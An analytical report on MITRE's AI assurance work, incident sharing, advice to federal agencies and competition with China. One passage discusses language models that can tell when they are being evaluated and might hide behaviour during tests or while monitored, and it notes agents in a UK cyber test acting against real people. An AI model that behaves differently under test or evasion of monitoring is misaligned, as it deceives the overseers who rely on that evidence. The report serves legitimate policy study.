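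Requiring several checks to fail before harm can occur can reduce the risk a lot, but only if the failures are independent. If a face check and a wristband scan each fail independently on 1 visit in 100, both should fail on about 1 visit in 10,000. But if a clerk attached the patient's photograph and wristband to the wrong record at admission, both checks would pass and the robot would use the wrong record. Testing the face check alone would never reveal this problem, which is a good reason to start with discovery.

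The team wrote rules for monitoring the robot and approving changes but did not put them into practice, so the pilot did not test the maintenance part of the method. The study is decent evidence that the process can find design problems early, but it provides little evidence about whether a plan keeps a system reliable for years.

### The AI Assurance and Discovery Lab

MITRE opened its AI Assurance and Discovery Lab in McLean on March 25, 2024. Federal agencies can bring AI systems there, and MITRE said at the opening that private companies would soon be able to as well. According to MITRE's *AI Assurance & Discovery Lab* page, the lab takes systems at any stage, from an idea to a product already in use.

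In the first step, staff and clients use a standard set of questions to find possible problems. They then search a knowledge base for relevant measures, datasets and earlier investigations. The lab also has a protected environment for testing language models, a guide to simulated attacks, and software that records how people respond to an AI system. Some tests use the client's own data, and others use synthetic data, according to slides MITRE (2024) presented that August. The resulting plan also covers model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy that can happen when conditions change.

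The lab's published tests are five short pilots. Besides the robot, staff examined a policy search tool, a system that recommends courses of action, a microscope that uses AI and augmented reality, and a biometric system. In one pilot, the developers had not properly captured expert knowledge of the task, which made some outputs less valid. No standard measure in the knowledge base was likely to catch this. The team also found that clients could stop after the first step and still have a useful report.

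Robbins and colleagues give no failure rates for the robot and only general lessons from the other four pilots. MITRE ran all five without a comparison group of similar systems tested in the usual way, so the pilots do not show how many of the problems ordinary testing would have caught.

### ATLAS and incident sharing

Before deployment, a team can only test for failures it has thought of. MITRE also collects reports of attacks and accidents involving AI systems already in use, so that organizations can learn from one another's experience.

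ATLAS, short for Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems, is MITRE's public knowledge base of attacks on AI. It groups attacks by the attacker's goal and general method, such as misleading a system with manipulated inputs or tampering with the data it learns from. More than 100 organizations in industry and government have helped shape its list of possible defenses. ATLAS also contains case studies. A slide deck from MITRE Engenuity (2024), MITRE's arm for work with companies, describes one in which criminals gained access to a tax system in Shanghai, sent invoices and stole $77 million.

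On October 2, 2024, MITRE (2024) launched a separate AI Incident Sharing initiative, which covers accidents as well as attacks. It came out of a project that ATLAS ran with MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research group that companies can join. Colter, Bendelac and colleagues (2024) explained in *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* that the aim was to spread news of vulnerabilities quickly. An organization that submits an incident can join a group that receives anonymized data about other incidents, according to IT Brew's *MITRE debuts AI incident sharing initiative* (2024).

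Sundar (2025) wrote that 16 member organizations supported the 2024 project. Security On Screen's *Cato Networks joins MITRE AI Incident Sharing Initiative* lists 16 collaborators, including Microsoft, Intel, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and HCA Healthcare. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are not among them. Their absence matters because developers are often the first to notice misuse of their models. For example, the think tank CNAS (2026) describes a cyberattack that Anthropic discovered through its own monitoring.

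Some frontier developers share information outside MITRE's initiative, through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded. In March 2025 the Forum announced a voluntary agreement for exchanging information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. Its *Progress Update* says that this includes information on biological and advanced cyber threats. A hospital that takes part only in MITRE's initiative might not hear about a problem that developers had already discussed.

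In its NTIA response, MITRE said companies hold back from sharing AI incidents because they fear losing trade secrets and damaging their reputation, and because they lack common terms for AI failures and their causes. It pointed to Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing, a program run by the Federal Aviation Administration and the aviation industry, as a model. Airlines contribute flight data and crew reports without identifying details, and competitors can learn from the combined results.

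This is a sensible model, but anonymity is probably easier in aviation. Airlines make many similar flights, while an unusual failure in a hospital's AI system might reveal which hospital it was, even if the report doesn't name it. If MITRE removes enough detail to prevent this, other hospitals may not learn what to fix. How MITRE handles this trade-off is unclear. The initiative's current size is also unknown, because no public count of submitted incidents has been found.

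### Whether an AI-ISAC exists

The Center's July 2024 transition memo asked the next administration to support the "recently established" AI-ISAC, a national center where organizations would pool reports of AI incidents. That description was premature at best, because in July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan directed the Department of Homeland Security, the Commerce Department's AI testing center and the National Cyber Director to establish an AI-ISAC, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The memo may refer to an earlier effort, but it does not identify one.

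The government's version, the AI-ISAC, was still being planned on February 3, 2026. Nick Andersen, a senior official at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), called it "a pre-decisional memo" and said he knew of no launch date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). Officials were trying not to duplicate what companies already did. The information technology industry's own sharing center, IT-ISAC, had raised a similar concern in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, which argues for using the existing centers. No later launch is known, so the AI-ISAC is probably not operating yet.

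The government launched a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle on July 14, 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse*. It collects information about software flaws that AI has discovered, so that companies can fix them. Its users should still report active incidents elsewhere, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026). A report that a hospital's AI system had become less accurate would not obviously fit Gold Eagle's purpose.

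On November 12, the administration's AI task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report attacks that use AI, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). ATLAS, by contrast, mainly covers attacks on AI systems. CISA, which works with many of these industries, had been absent from public discussion of the task force, Geller reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026).

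Companies that share AI incidents may also lack legal protection. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies from some liability when they share information about cyber threats, but in mid-November it was again close to expiring. It may also offer little protection for reports of incidents that involve no attack, such as bias or declining performance, which MITRE wanted the AI-ISAC to cover too.

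### MITRE's work with NIST

NIST sponsors MITRE's cybersecurity FFRDC and is also an audience for MITRE's advice. MITRE based its assurance process partly on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. The framework describes in general terms how an organization should identify, measure and manage AI risks, and MITRE tries to supply the engineering detail in the four steps of its process.

In its 2023 response to NTIA, MITRE also suggested NIST's framework as a common foundation that each industry's regulator could adapt, and NIST's glossary as a starting point for shared definitions. Formal standards take years, so MITRE proposed that a White House science council set temporary definitions for federal agencies. The council had done this for biometrics in the mid-2000s, and most organizations outside government adopted its definitions voluntarily.

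In February 2024, NIST (2024) named the first members of a consortium to support its new US AI Safety Institute, including Anthropic, Apple, Amazon, Bank of America and the nonprofit Apollo Research. Five months later, the Center's transition memo proposed a new National AI Center of Excellence without mentioning the institute. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and shifted its emphasis toward national security and competition.

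CAISI now tests AI models, work that MITRE's process largely leaves out. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let it test their models before release (Gold, *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*). CAISI has also published evaluations of Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. However, the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) found no public record of how agencies use the results.

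Under MITRE's process, an agency that wanted to build a service on one of these models could start its risk assessment with CAISI's findings, then test the risks specific to its own service. Robbins and colleagues thought that assuring AI "in a general sense" was not very useful, or even feasible. That is right for finished products, but less so for the models they are built on.

NIST has also funded two AI centers with MITRE. BABL AI's *MITRE Releases AI Security and Safety Framework for Incoming Administration* describes joint work from around the start of 2026 on advanced manufacturing and on defending against cyber threats that use AI. Both subjects are close to MITRE's earlier advice, but the funding is too recent to judge by its results.

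### The case for assurance and its limits

MITRE has a good argument for assuring each use separately. A general test of a vision model would not have revealed that the hospital robot gets lost, or that patients dislike waiting for it. The method also builds on decades of safety engineering, so a hospital or aircraft manufacturer would recognize most of it.

A weakness of the method is that companies do not have to use it, so the Center's memo recommended that the government require Assurance Plans. It proposed starting work on directives to agencies within the new president's first 100 days. These directives would still not cover many private uses of AI unless regulators in each industry made similar rules.

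A requirement would also need a way to decide how much assurance is enough. In 2023 MITRE told NTIA that standards for rating the consequences of an AI system were "critically lacking". Robbins and colleagues said much the same in 2024. In 2025 Ward, Stanley and colleagues noted in *The AI Assurance Landscape (v1.0)* that organizations had published more than 50 assurance frameworks without settling on a standard approach. Two agencies could therefore write equally thorough plans for similar systems and accept very different risks.

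MITRE's NTIA response suggests that the government could protect officials and managers who followed a recommended decision process, even if the AI system later caused harm. This might encourage cautious organizations to use the process. But without agreed thresholds, the protection could also reward people for completing the paperwork on a system they should have rejected.

Capable models create a harder problem, because they may behave differently when they recognize a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested models on 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. The best model told them apart much better than chance, though not as well as people did. A model that recognizes a test won't necessarily hide anything during it, but it has one of the abilities it would need to do so, and hiding something would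 undermine the evidence in an Assurance Plan.

MITRE has a partial answer. It told NTIA that testing and good governance "cannot eliminate all risk", and recommended monitoring important systems after deployment. Monitoring should catch a model that performs worse in a real hospital than in the lab, but it helps less if the first failure is catastrophic or if the model can also tell when someone is watching. This objection hardly applies to the robot's location system, but it is serious for AI agents with access to computer networks. Testing such agents also carries risks. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute disclosed in its *Incident Report* that agents in a cyber test had acted against real people and organizations.

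MITRE also has a stake in the network of labs that the Center's memo proposed. It usually replies that it has no shareholders, but that does not show that its own lab is the right model. MITRE's *AI Assurance* web page says that the lab "sets the gold standard", but five pilots that MITRE ran itself are weak evidence for this. An outside lab could test this claim by assessing one of the systems from the pilots and comparing the risks it found with MITRE's list.

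## Government use of AI, national strategy and competition with China

In 2023 MITRE thought the United States was adopting AI too slowly, partly because people had no reliable way to tell whether a system was safe to use. Its July response to OSTP on a national AI strategy said that a lack of legal protection made people too cautious about AI, and that adopters underestimated what it costs to run. It asked for "safe harbor" in laboratories and sandboxes, where developers could explore new uses and find problems early.

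MITRE also wanted officials to compare AI with current practice instead of with perfection. For example, lenders overlook some creditworthy people because they have little credit history, and MITRE thought AI could identify more of them from evidence such as income and employment.

This is a sensible rule, but average performance can improve while one group does worse. Suppose caseworkers wrongly reject 8 percent of benefit claims from every group. An AI system wrongly rejects 4 percent of the 900 claims from one group and 14 percent of the 100 claims from another. It makes 50 errors instead of 80, but the smaller group's errors rise from 8 to 14. In December, MITRE (2023) told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) that agencies should monitor performance for each group separately.

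### Advice to OMB on agency use of AI

OMB was drafting a memorandum to carry out President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. The memorandum would require agencies to appoint chief AI officers and follow minimum practices for systems that could affect people's safety or rights. MITRE, whose response listed the Center as its contact, supported this approach but asked for changes.

MITRE wanted OMB to give the new agency AI officers a small core of defined powers that each agency could adapt. It said the officers should have a say in AI spending but not sole control of it, because the staff who need a system usually pay for it. It also recommended that agencies create new AI boards only where existing boards could not do the work. MITRE thought few people had both the required senior rank and enough knowledge of AI, so it suggested making the rank a later goal.

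MITRE recommended a "crawl, walk, run" approach to generative AI. An agency might begin by using a commercial model to summarize meetings, then adapt one to search its own documents, and later use one to help plan operations. MITRE said contracts should let agencies test the AI model separately from the rest of a product, and auditors should check that vendors keep their promises after the sale. It also wanted agencies to check their testing software, because a faulty tool could miss a dangerous failure.

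At the time, 21 agencies had published inventories listing about 500 uses of AI, in widely varying detail. MITRE wanted each entry to explain what a system did, how it performed and how staff used it. It also warned that agencies were probably underestimating the cost of assurance, and urged OMB to do more to encourage useful AI. MITRE was therefore pressing for faster adoption well before the Trump administration took office.

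### The response on the AI Action Plan

By March 2025 President Trump had rescinded Biden's order, and OSTP was asking how to sustain American dominance in AI without burdensome requirements. MITRE answered with four "levers," which it had developed in a 2023 paper, for moving technology from the laboratory to the market.

| Lever | Aim | Examples | Federal role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulate | Make early research less risky | Quantum AI, brain-inspired computing | Fund basic research |
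| Mobilize | Involve users early in development | Drug discovery, self-driving vehicles | Support innovation hubs and clarify rules |
| Demonstrate | Show that a technology works in practice | Defense, medical diagnosis | Provide data, test sites and pilot projects |
| Engage | Help industry adopt mature technology | Factory automation, fraud detection | Offer tax credits, grants and flexible rules |

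The levers are useful for deciding what kind of help a technology needs, but they fit general-purpose models less well because the same model can be mature for customer service but untested for military planning.

MITRE made recommendations in four areas: public-private partnerships, lower barriers to adoption, security, and the workforce. On regulation, it asked for "minimal, targeted rules", legal protection for early adopters, and new policies where the lack of rules was causing gridlock. It did not name any regulations to repeal. On procurement, it wanted faster purchasing and systems built from interchangeable parts, so that an agency could change one supplier without replacing the whole system.

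MITRE also wanted agencies and companies to share more high-quality data, and criticized policies that kept data in silos. Some of those policies protect privacy, but MITRE did not say which should stay.

To improve security, MITRE proposed that the government create a vetting system, similar to security clearances, for people in critical private AI programs. It wanted the guidelines finished in 2025 and fully in use by 2026. It also wanted officials to adjust export controls as intelligence about threats changed, while keeping updates predictable for companies. These aims conflict, since a rule that follows the latest intelligence will sometimes surprise exporters.

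For the workforce, MITRE recommended teaching AI in schools, retraining workers through community colleges, and asking companies to fund apprenticeships and commit to hiring graduates.

### Grand Challenges and Federal Frontier Labs

In May, Garris and colleagues wrote MITRE's response on the national AI research plan. They proposed Grand Challenges, large research goals that the government would set where private investment was unlikely to keep America ahead. In its March response, MITRE had suggested biotechnology, semiconductors, energy, manufacturing and cybersecurity, and it now added national security and efficient government.

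Companies already spend heavily on several of these subjects, including drug discovery and chip design, so MITRE needed to explain what the companies were neglecting. The challenges also lack measurable targets. "Optimize energy production" is a research area without a goal that people could check, such as halving the time it takes to connect a power plant to the grid.

Federal Frontier Labs, which MITRE described as partnerships between commercial AI developers, universities and government experts, would carry out much of this work. They would adapt existing models to federal missions and train specialized models on government data, including health, defense and intelligence data. Some researchers would look for alternatives to the transformer, the design behind today's leading language models. Others would work on models small enough for portable equipment or on federated learning, which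 trains a model across several sites without moving their data to one place.

Federated learning has since made progress without a new lab. *From Pilots to Production* (2026) describes how Sandia, Lawrence Livermore and Los Alamos national laboratories trained language models together without moving restricted data. The laboratories found that training across sites was feasible at scale, though some barriers appeared only under production conditions. The result supports MITRE's technical idea but weakens the case for a new institution, since existing laboratories could do the work.

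MITRE said in both 2025 responses that packaged "exascale" computing pods could produce working government clusters within 12 months of authorization. It did not break those 12 months into stages, estimate the cost, or say whether the period would start when Congress approved a program or when it provided the money, which can happen much later. The claim is plausible for small clusters in buildings that already have enough power and cooling, but less convincing for classified clusters, which also need security approval.

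### The Federal AI Sandbox

MITRE cited its own Federal AI Sandbox as an example of the infrastructure it had in mind. *Pioneering the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes the Sandbox as a $20 million supercomputer in Ashburn, Virginia. It opened in late 2024 with 248 NVIDIA H100 chips and 9 petabytes of storage. All of MITRE's federal sponsors can use it, including for sensitive but unclassified information, according to an updated fact sheet with the same title (2026).

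The fact sheet lists the machine's speed as one exaflop, or 10¹⁸ operations per second, for low-precision AI calculations. At that speed, a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold that several states use to define a frontier model, would take more than three years, even if every chip ran at full speed throughout. A run of 10²⁴ operations would take about 12 days. The Sandbox is therefore large enough to adapt models or train specialized ones, but too small to compete with leading developers. By comparison, the British research supercomputer described in *Isambard-AI* (2024) has 5,448 chips and a rated speed of 21 exaflops.

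If MITRE meant the same kind of exaflop in its 2025 proposals, one pod would have about as much computing power as the Sandbox. A government lab would need many pods to do frontier research.

When MITRE announced the first uses of its Federal AI Sandbox in October 2024, it planned to train three foundation models (large models that people can adapt to many tasks) for weather, social services and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure (MITRE, 2024). Manchenton reports in *Top Publication Honors Impact of MITRE's Federal AI Sandbox* that in its first year the Sandbox was used to train foundation models and host experiments in these areas and in image analysis. The project also won a CIO 100 award for business technology.

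*MITRE's Federal AI Sandbox Unleashes AI's Potential for Public Good*, published by the Sandbox's supplier, NVIDIA, reports a 300-fold increase in performance over MITRE's earlier AI computers. This figure does not measure the benefit to agencies. NVIDIA also describes work with the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration on ocean forecasts at a resolution of one kilometer, but does not report how accurate they are. MITRE does not report how much faster any agency processed benefit claims. MITRE has shown that it can build and run a cluster, but there is no public evidence yet of how much the Sandbox has improved government services.

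### Overlap with federal policy

The White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, four months after MITRE's response. The text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) has much in common with MITRE's advice. It says slow adoption is holding AI back and proposes regulatory sandboxes, secure computing for restricted federal data, a shared procurement system and an AI-ISAC. It also suggests that relevant FFRDCs help write standards for high-security data centers.

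Other parts of the plan have no counterpart in MITRE's response. The plan would limit some AI funding for states with burdensome AI rules and have agencies buy language models only from developers whose systems are free of "top-down ideological bias".

The similarities do not prove that MITRE influenced the plan. The Institute for Security and Technology also saw many of its concerns reflected in the administration's orders, according to its *IST Statement on President Trump's AI Action Plan and Related Executive Orders* (2025). Secure computing and easier procurement were common ideas. It would be better evidence if the plan had adopted a distinctive MITRE proposal such as Federal Frontier Labs, but its recommendations on research and computing do not include that proposal.

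In November 2025, President Trump ordered the Genesis Mission, which directs the Department of Energy to combine supercomputers, federal scientific data and specialized AI models to work on national challenges. It is the federal project closest to MITRE's open-science proposal, but the department's laboratories had been developing similar plans for years, and MITRE had cited one of them.

Federal testing has also moved toward the test environments and better data that MITRE, among many others, had asked for. Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that NIST's new AI Technology Evaluation will use exclusive data to grade models. The first tests cover quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to Bennet (2026) in *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*.

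### The argument about China

In July 2023, MITRE told OSTP that one of the main national security risks was adopting AI more slowly than adversaries. MITRE made this concern its opening argument in March 2025, writing that China was using AI to control data, influence markets and gain military advantage, and that the United States had to speed up both innovation and adoption.

In its May response, MITRE also argued that commercial labs had given America an early lead, but that every nation could use the results of commercial innovation. America therefore needed an advantage that others could not buy, and MITRE thought that training AI on the government's exclusive data could provide one.

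MITRE's argument is partly right. American and Chinese hospitals may be able to use similar models, but only the US government has the records of its own veterans' health system. However, MITRE gave no evidence that specialized models trained on such data would outperform a new general-purpose model that could consult the data when needed. Commercial AI is also less equally available than MITRE suggested, as the June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models showed.

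MITRE did not measure the AI competition between the United States and China either. It cited three policy papers, one of them its own, as evidence of Chinese theft and sabotage, and it did not compare how widely the two governments use AI. The Action Plan directs defense and intelligence officials to keep such comparisons up to date, so better evidence may exist but be classified.

The case for acceleration is strongest in defense. If a hostile government can use AI to find flaws in American networks, defenders need tools at least as good, and American safety rules will not slow the attacker down. Delay also means that people at home wait longer for benefits or medical care that AI could improve. Countries that lead in AI also have more influence over technical standards.

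The opposing argument is that testing takes time, and each side has a reason to skip it if it thinks the other will. A country that rushes may deploy systems it cannot control, and rivals can steal a powerful model that its developer has not secured. MITRE's warning that agencies underestimate the cost of assurance adds to this concern, since agencies facing a deadline are likely to cut work they have not budgeted for.

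The strength of this objection depends partly on the size of the lead. If testing delayed a model by three months, a developer would stay in front if it were six months ahead, but not if it were only one month ahead. In late 2026 the best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones, so there is time for some testing, but not for unlimited delay.

Competition with China is also a stronger reason to adopt AI quickly for some uses than for others. Testing a benefits system for another month would give China almost no advantage, but leaving a known vulnerability in a power grid's defenses for as long could be dangerous. MITRE's 2025 responses cite this competition to support faster adoption almost everywhere, which applies a good security argument too broadly.

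The administration's AI Action Plan adopted the same framing. *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (Ford, 2025) describes it as focused on American supremacy in a race with China. The plan still addresses some safety concerns, and *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (Bullock, 2025) praises its section on testing frontier models for national security risks.

### How the advice changed between administrations

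Both before and after the change of administration, MITRE's basic regulatory position was that existing agencies should oversee AI in their own industries, though its emphasis changed.

| Subject | 2023 and 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators | Use existing sector regulators | Use existing sector regulators |
| Auditability | An executive order within six months, plus disclosure of training data | Standards and voluntary transparency, with no call for an order |
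| Assurance | Required in each sector | Research, laboratories and light federal involvement |
| Adoption | Protect people who make informed decisions | The same protection, plus tax credits, grants and subsidies |
| Fairness | A full section on using AI to reduce unequal treatment | No comparable section |
| Foreign rivals | A concern within national security | A main reason for the whole strategy |

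By 2025 companies were planning far larger data centers, and the March response cited Stargate, a major private computing project. This may help explain the proposals for government computing. But neither 2025 response gives evidence that mandatory auditability had failed or become unnecessary, so new evidence does not explain why MITRE stopped asking for it.

The agencies' questions explain more of the difference. In 2023 OMB asked about minimum practices for AI that affects safety and rights, while in 2025 OSTP asked about dominance and unnecessary burdens, so any respondent would have emphasized different things. However, MITRE chose softer wording in its March response, even though the section on auditability was an obvious place to repeat its 2024 recommendation.

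MITRE's dependence on its sponsors may explain that choice. Wash100's *Mark Peters* reports a $584 million contract to keep running one FFRDC for the Air Force. MITRE wrote the March response while agencies were cancelling its contracts, for an administration that had made deregulation a priority. No public document shows that a sponsor asked for softer advice. MITRE may simply have thought that a request for a mandate would be ignored, though that would still mean it changed its advice to suit the audience.

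The most likely explanation is that the questions caused most of the shift in emphasis, and that MITRE's wish to stay useful to the new administration helped remove the mandate. But there is also evidence of independence, since MITRE told the Biden administration that it was too focused on risk and the Trump administration that AI still needed assurance and transparency. A future administration that favors strict regulation would provide a better test. If MITRE then called for mandates again without new evidence, its advice would seem to depend on what its sponsors want.

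MITRE's proposals for institutions like itself changed much less. In its July 2023 response, it proposed an "Operator" to coordinate the national strategy, hold sensitive data and act as a trusted third party, and cited its own aviation safety work as an example of such a role. That December it listed a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) among the ways to coordinate agencies' AI work, and in 2025 it again proposed roles for FFRDCs. FFRDCs may be well suited to these jobs, but an agency should compare them with universities, national laboratories and its own staff before accepting MITRE's advice.

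### Testing and adoption in 2026

Mark Peters, MITRE's chief executive, continued to argue for speed in a January 29, 2026 interview, ExecutiveBiz's *MITRE CEO Mark Peters Lays Out a New Playbook for Scaling Federal*. He said that inventing a technology first does not matter if competitors deploy it faster, and pointed to rivals with "tightly integrated state-backed systems". He called FFRDCs a "national risk-reduction mechanism" because they can test uncertain ideas before companies invest in them. He measured progress by how often new technology becomes part of a permanent, funded government program.

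ExecutiveBiz reported that by July, Peters was arguing that the country should connect and adapt its existing research institutions instead of building new ones. Federal Frontier Labs could fit this approach if existing laboratories hosted them, but not if they were set up as a separate new organization.

In August he linked speed to assurance. MITRE's *Activating the National Vision for Science* (2026) quotes him as saying that independent testing and evaluation are "not barriers to adoption, they are what enable adoption at scale". This is often true. A hospital that cannot judge an AI product is more likely to buy it after a trustworthy outsider has tested it. But some products will fail, and a good test should then stop or delay their adoption. Agencies should judge a testing program partly by whether it ever rejects a product.

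Agencies also need staff who can understand the results. Peters told ExecutiveBiz that agencies struggle to attract technical specialists and that FFRDCs can supply lasting expertise. *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it*, an October 2026 commentary in Federal News Network, calls for rebuilding the government's own expertise. Both can help, but an agency without its own experts would have to rely on MITRE's judgment of an AI system, with little ability to judge MITRE's work.
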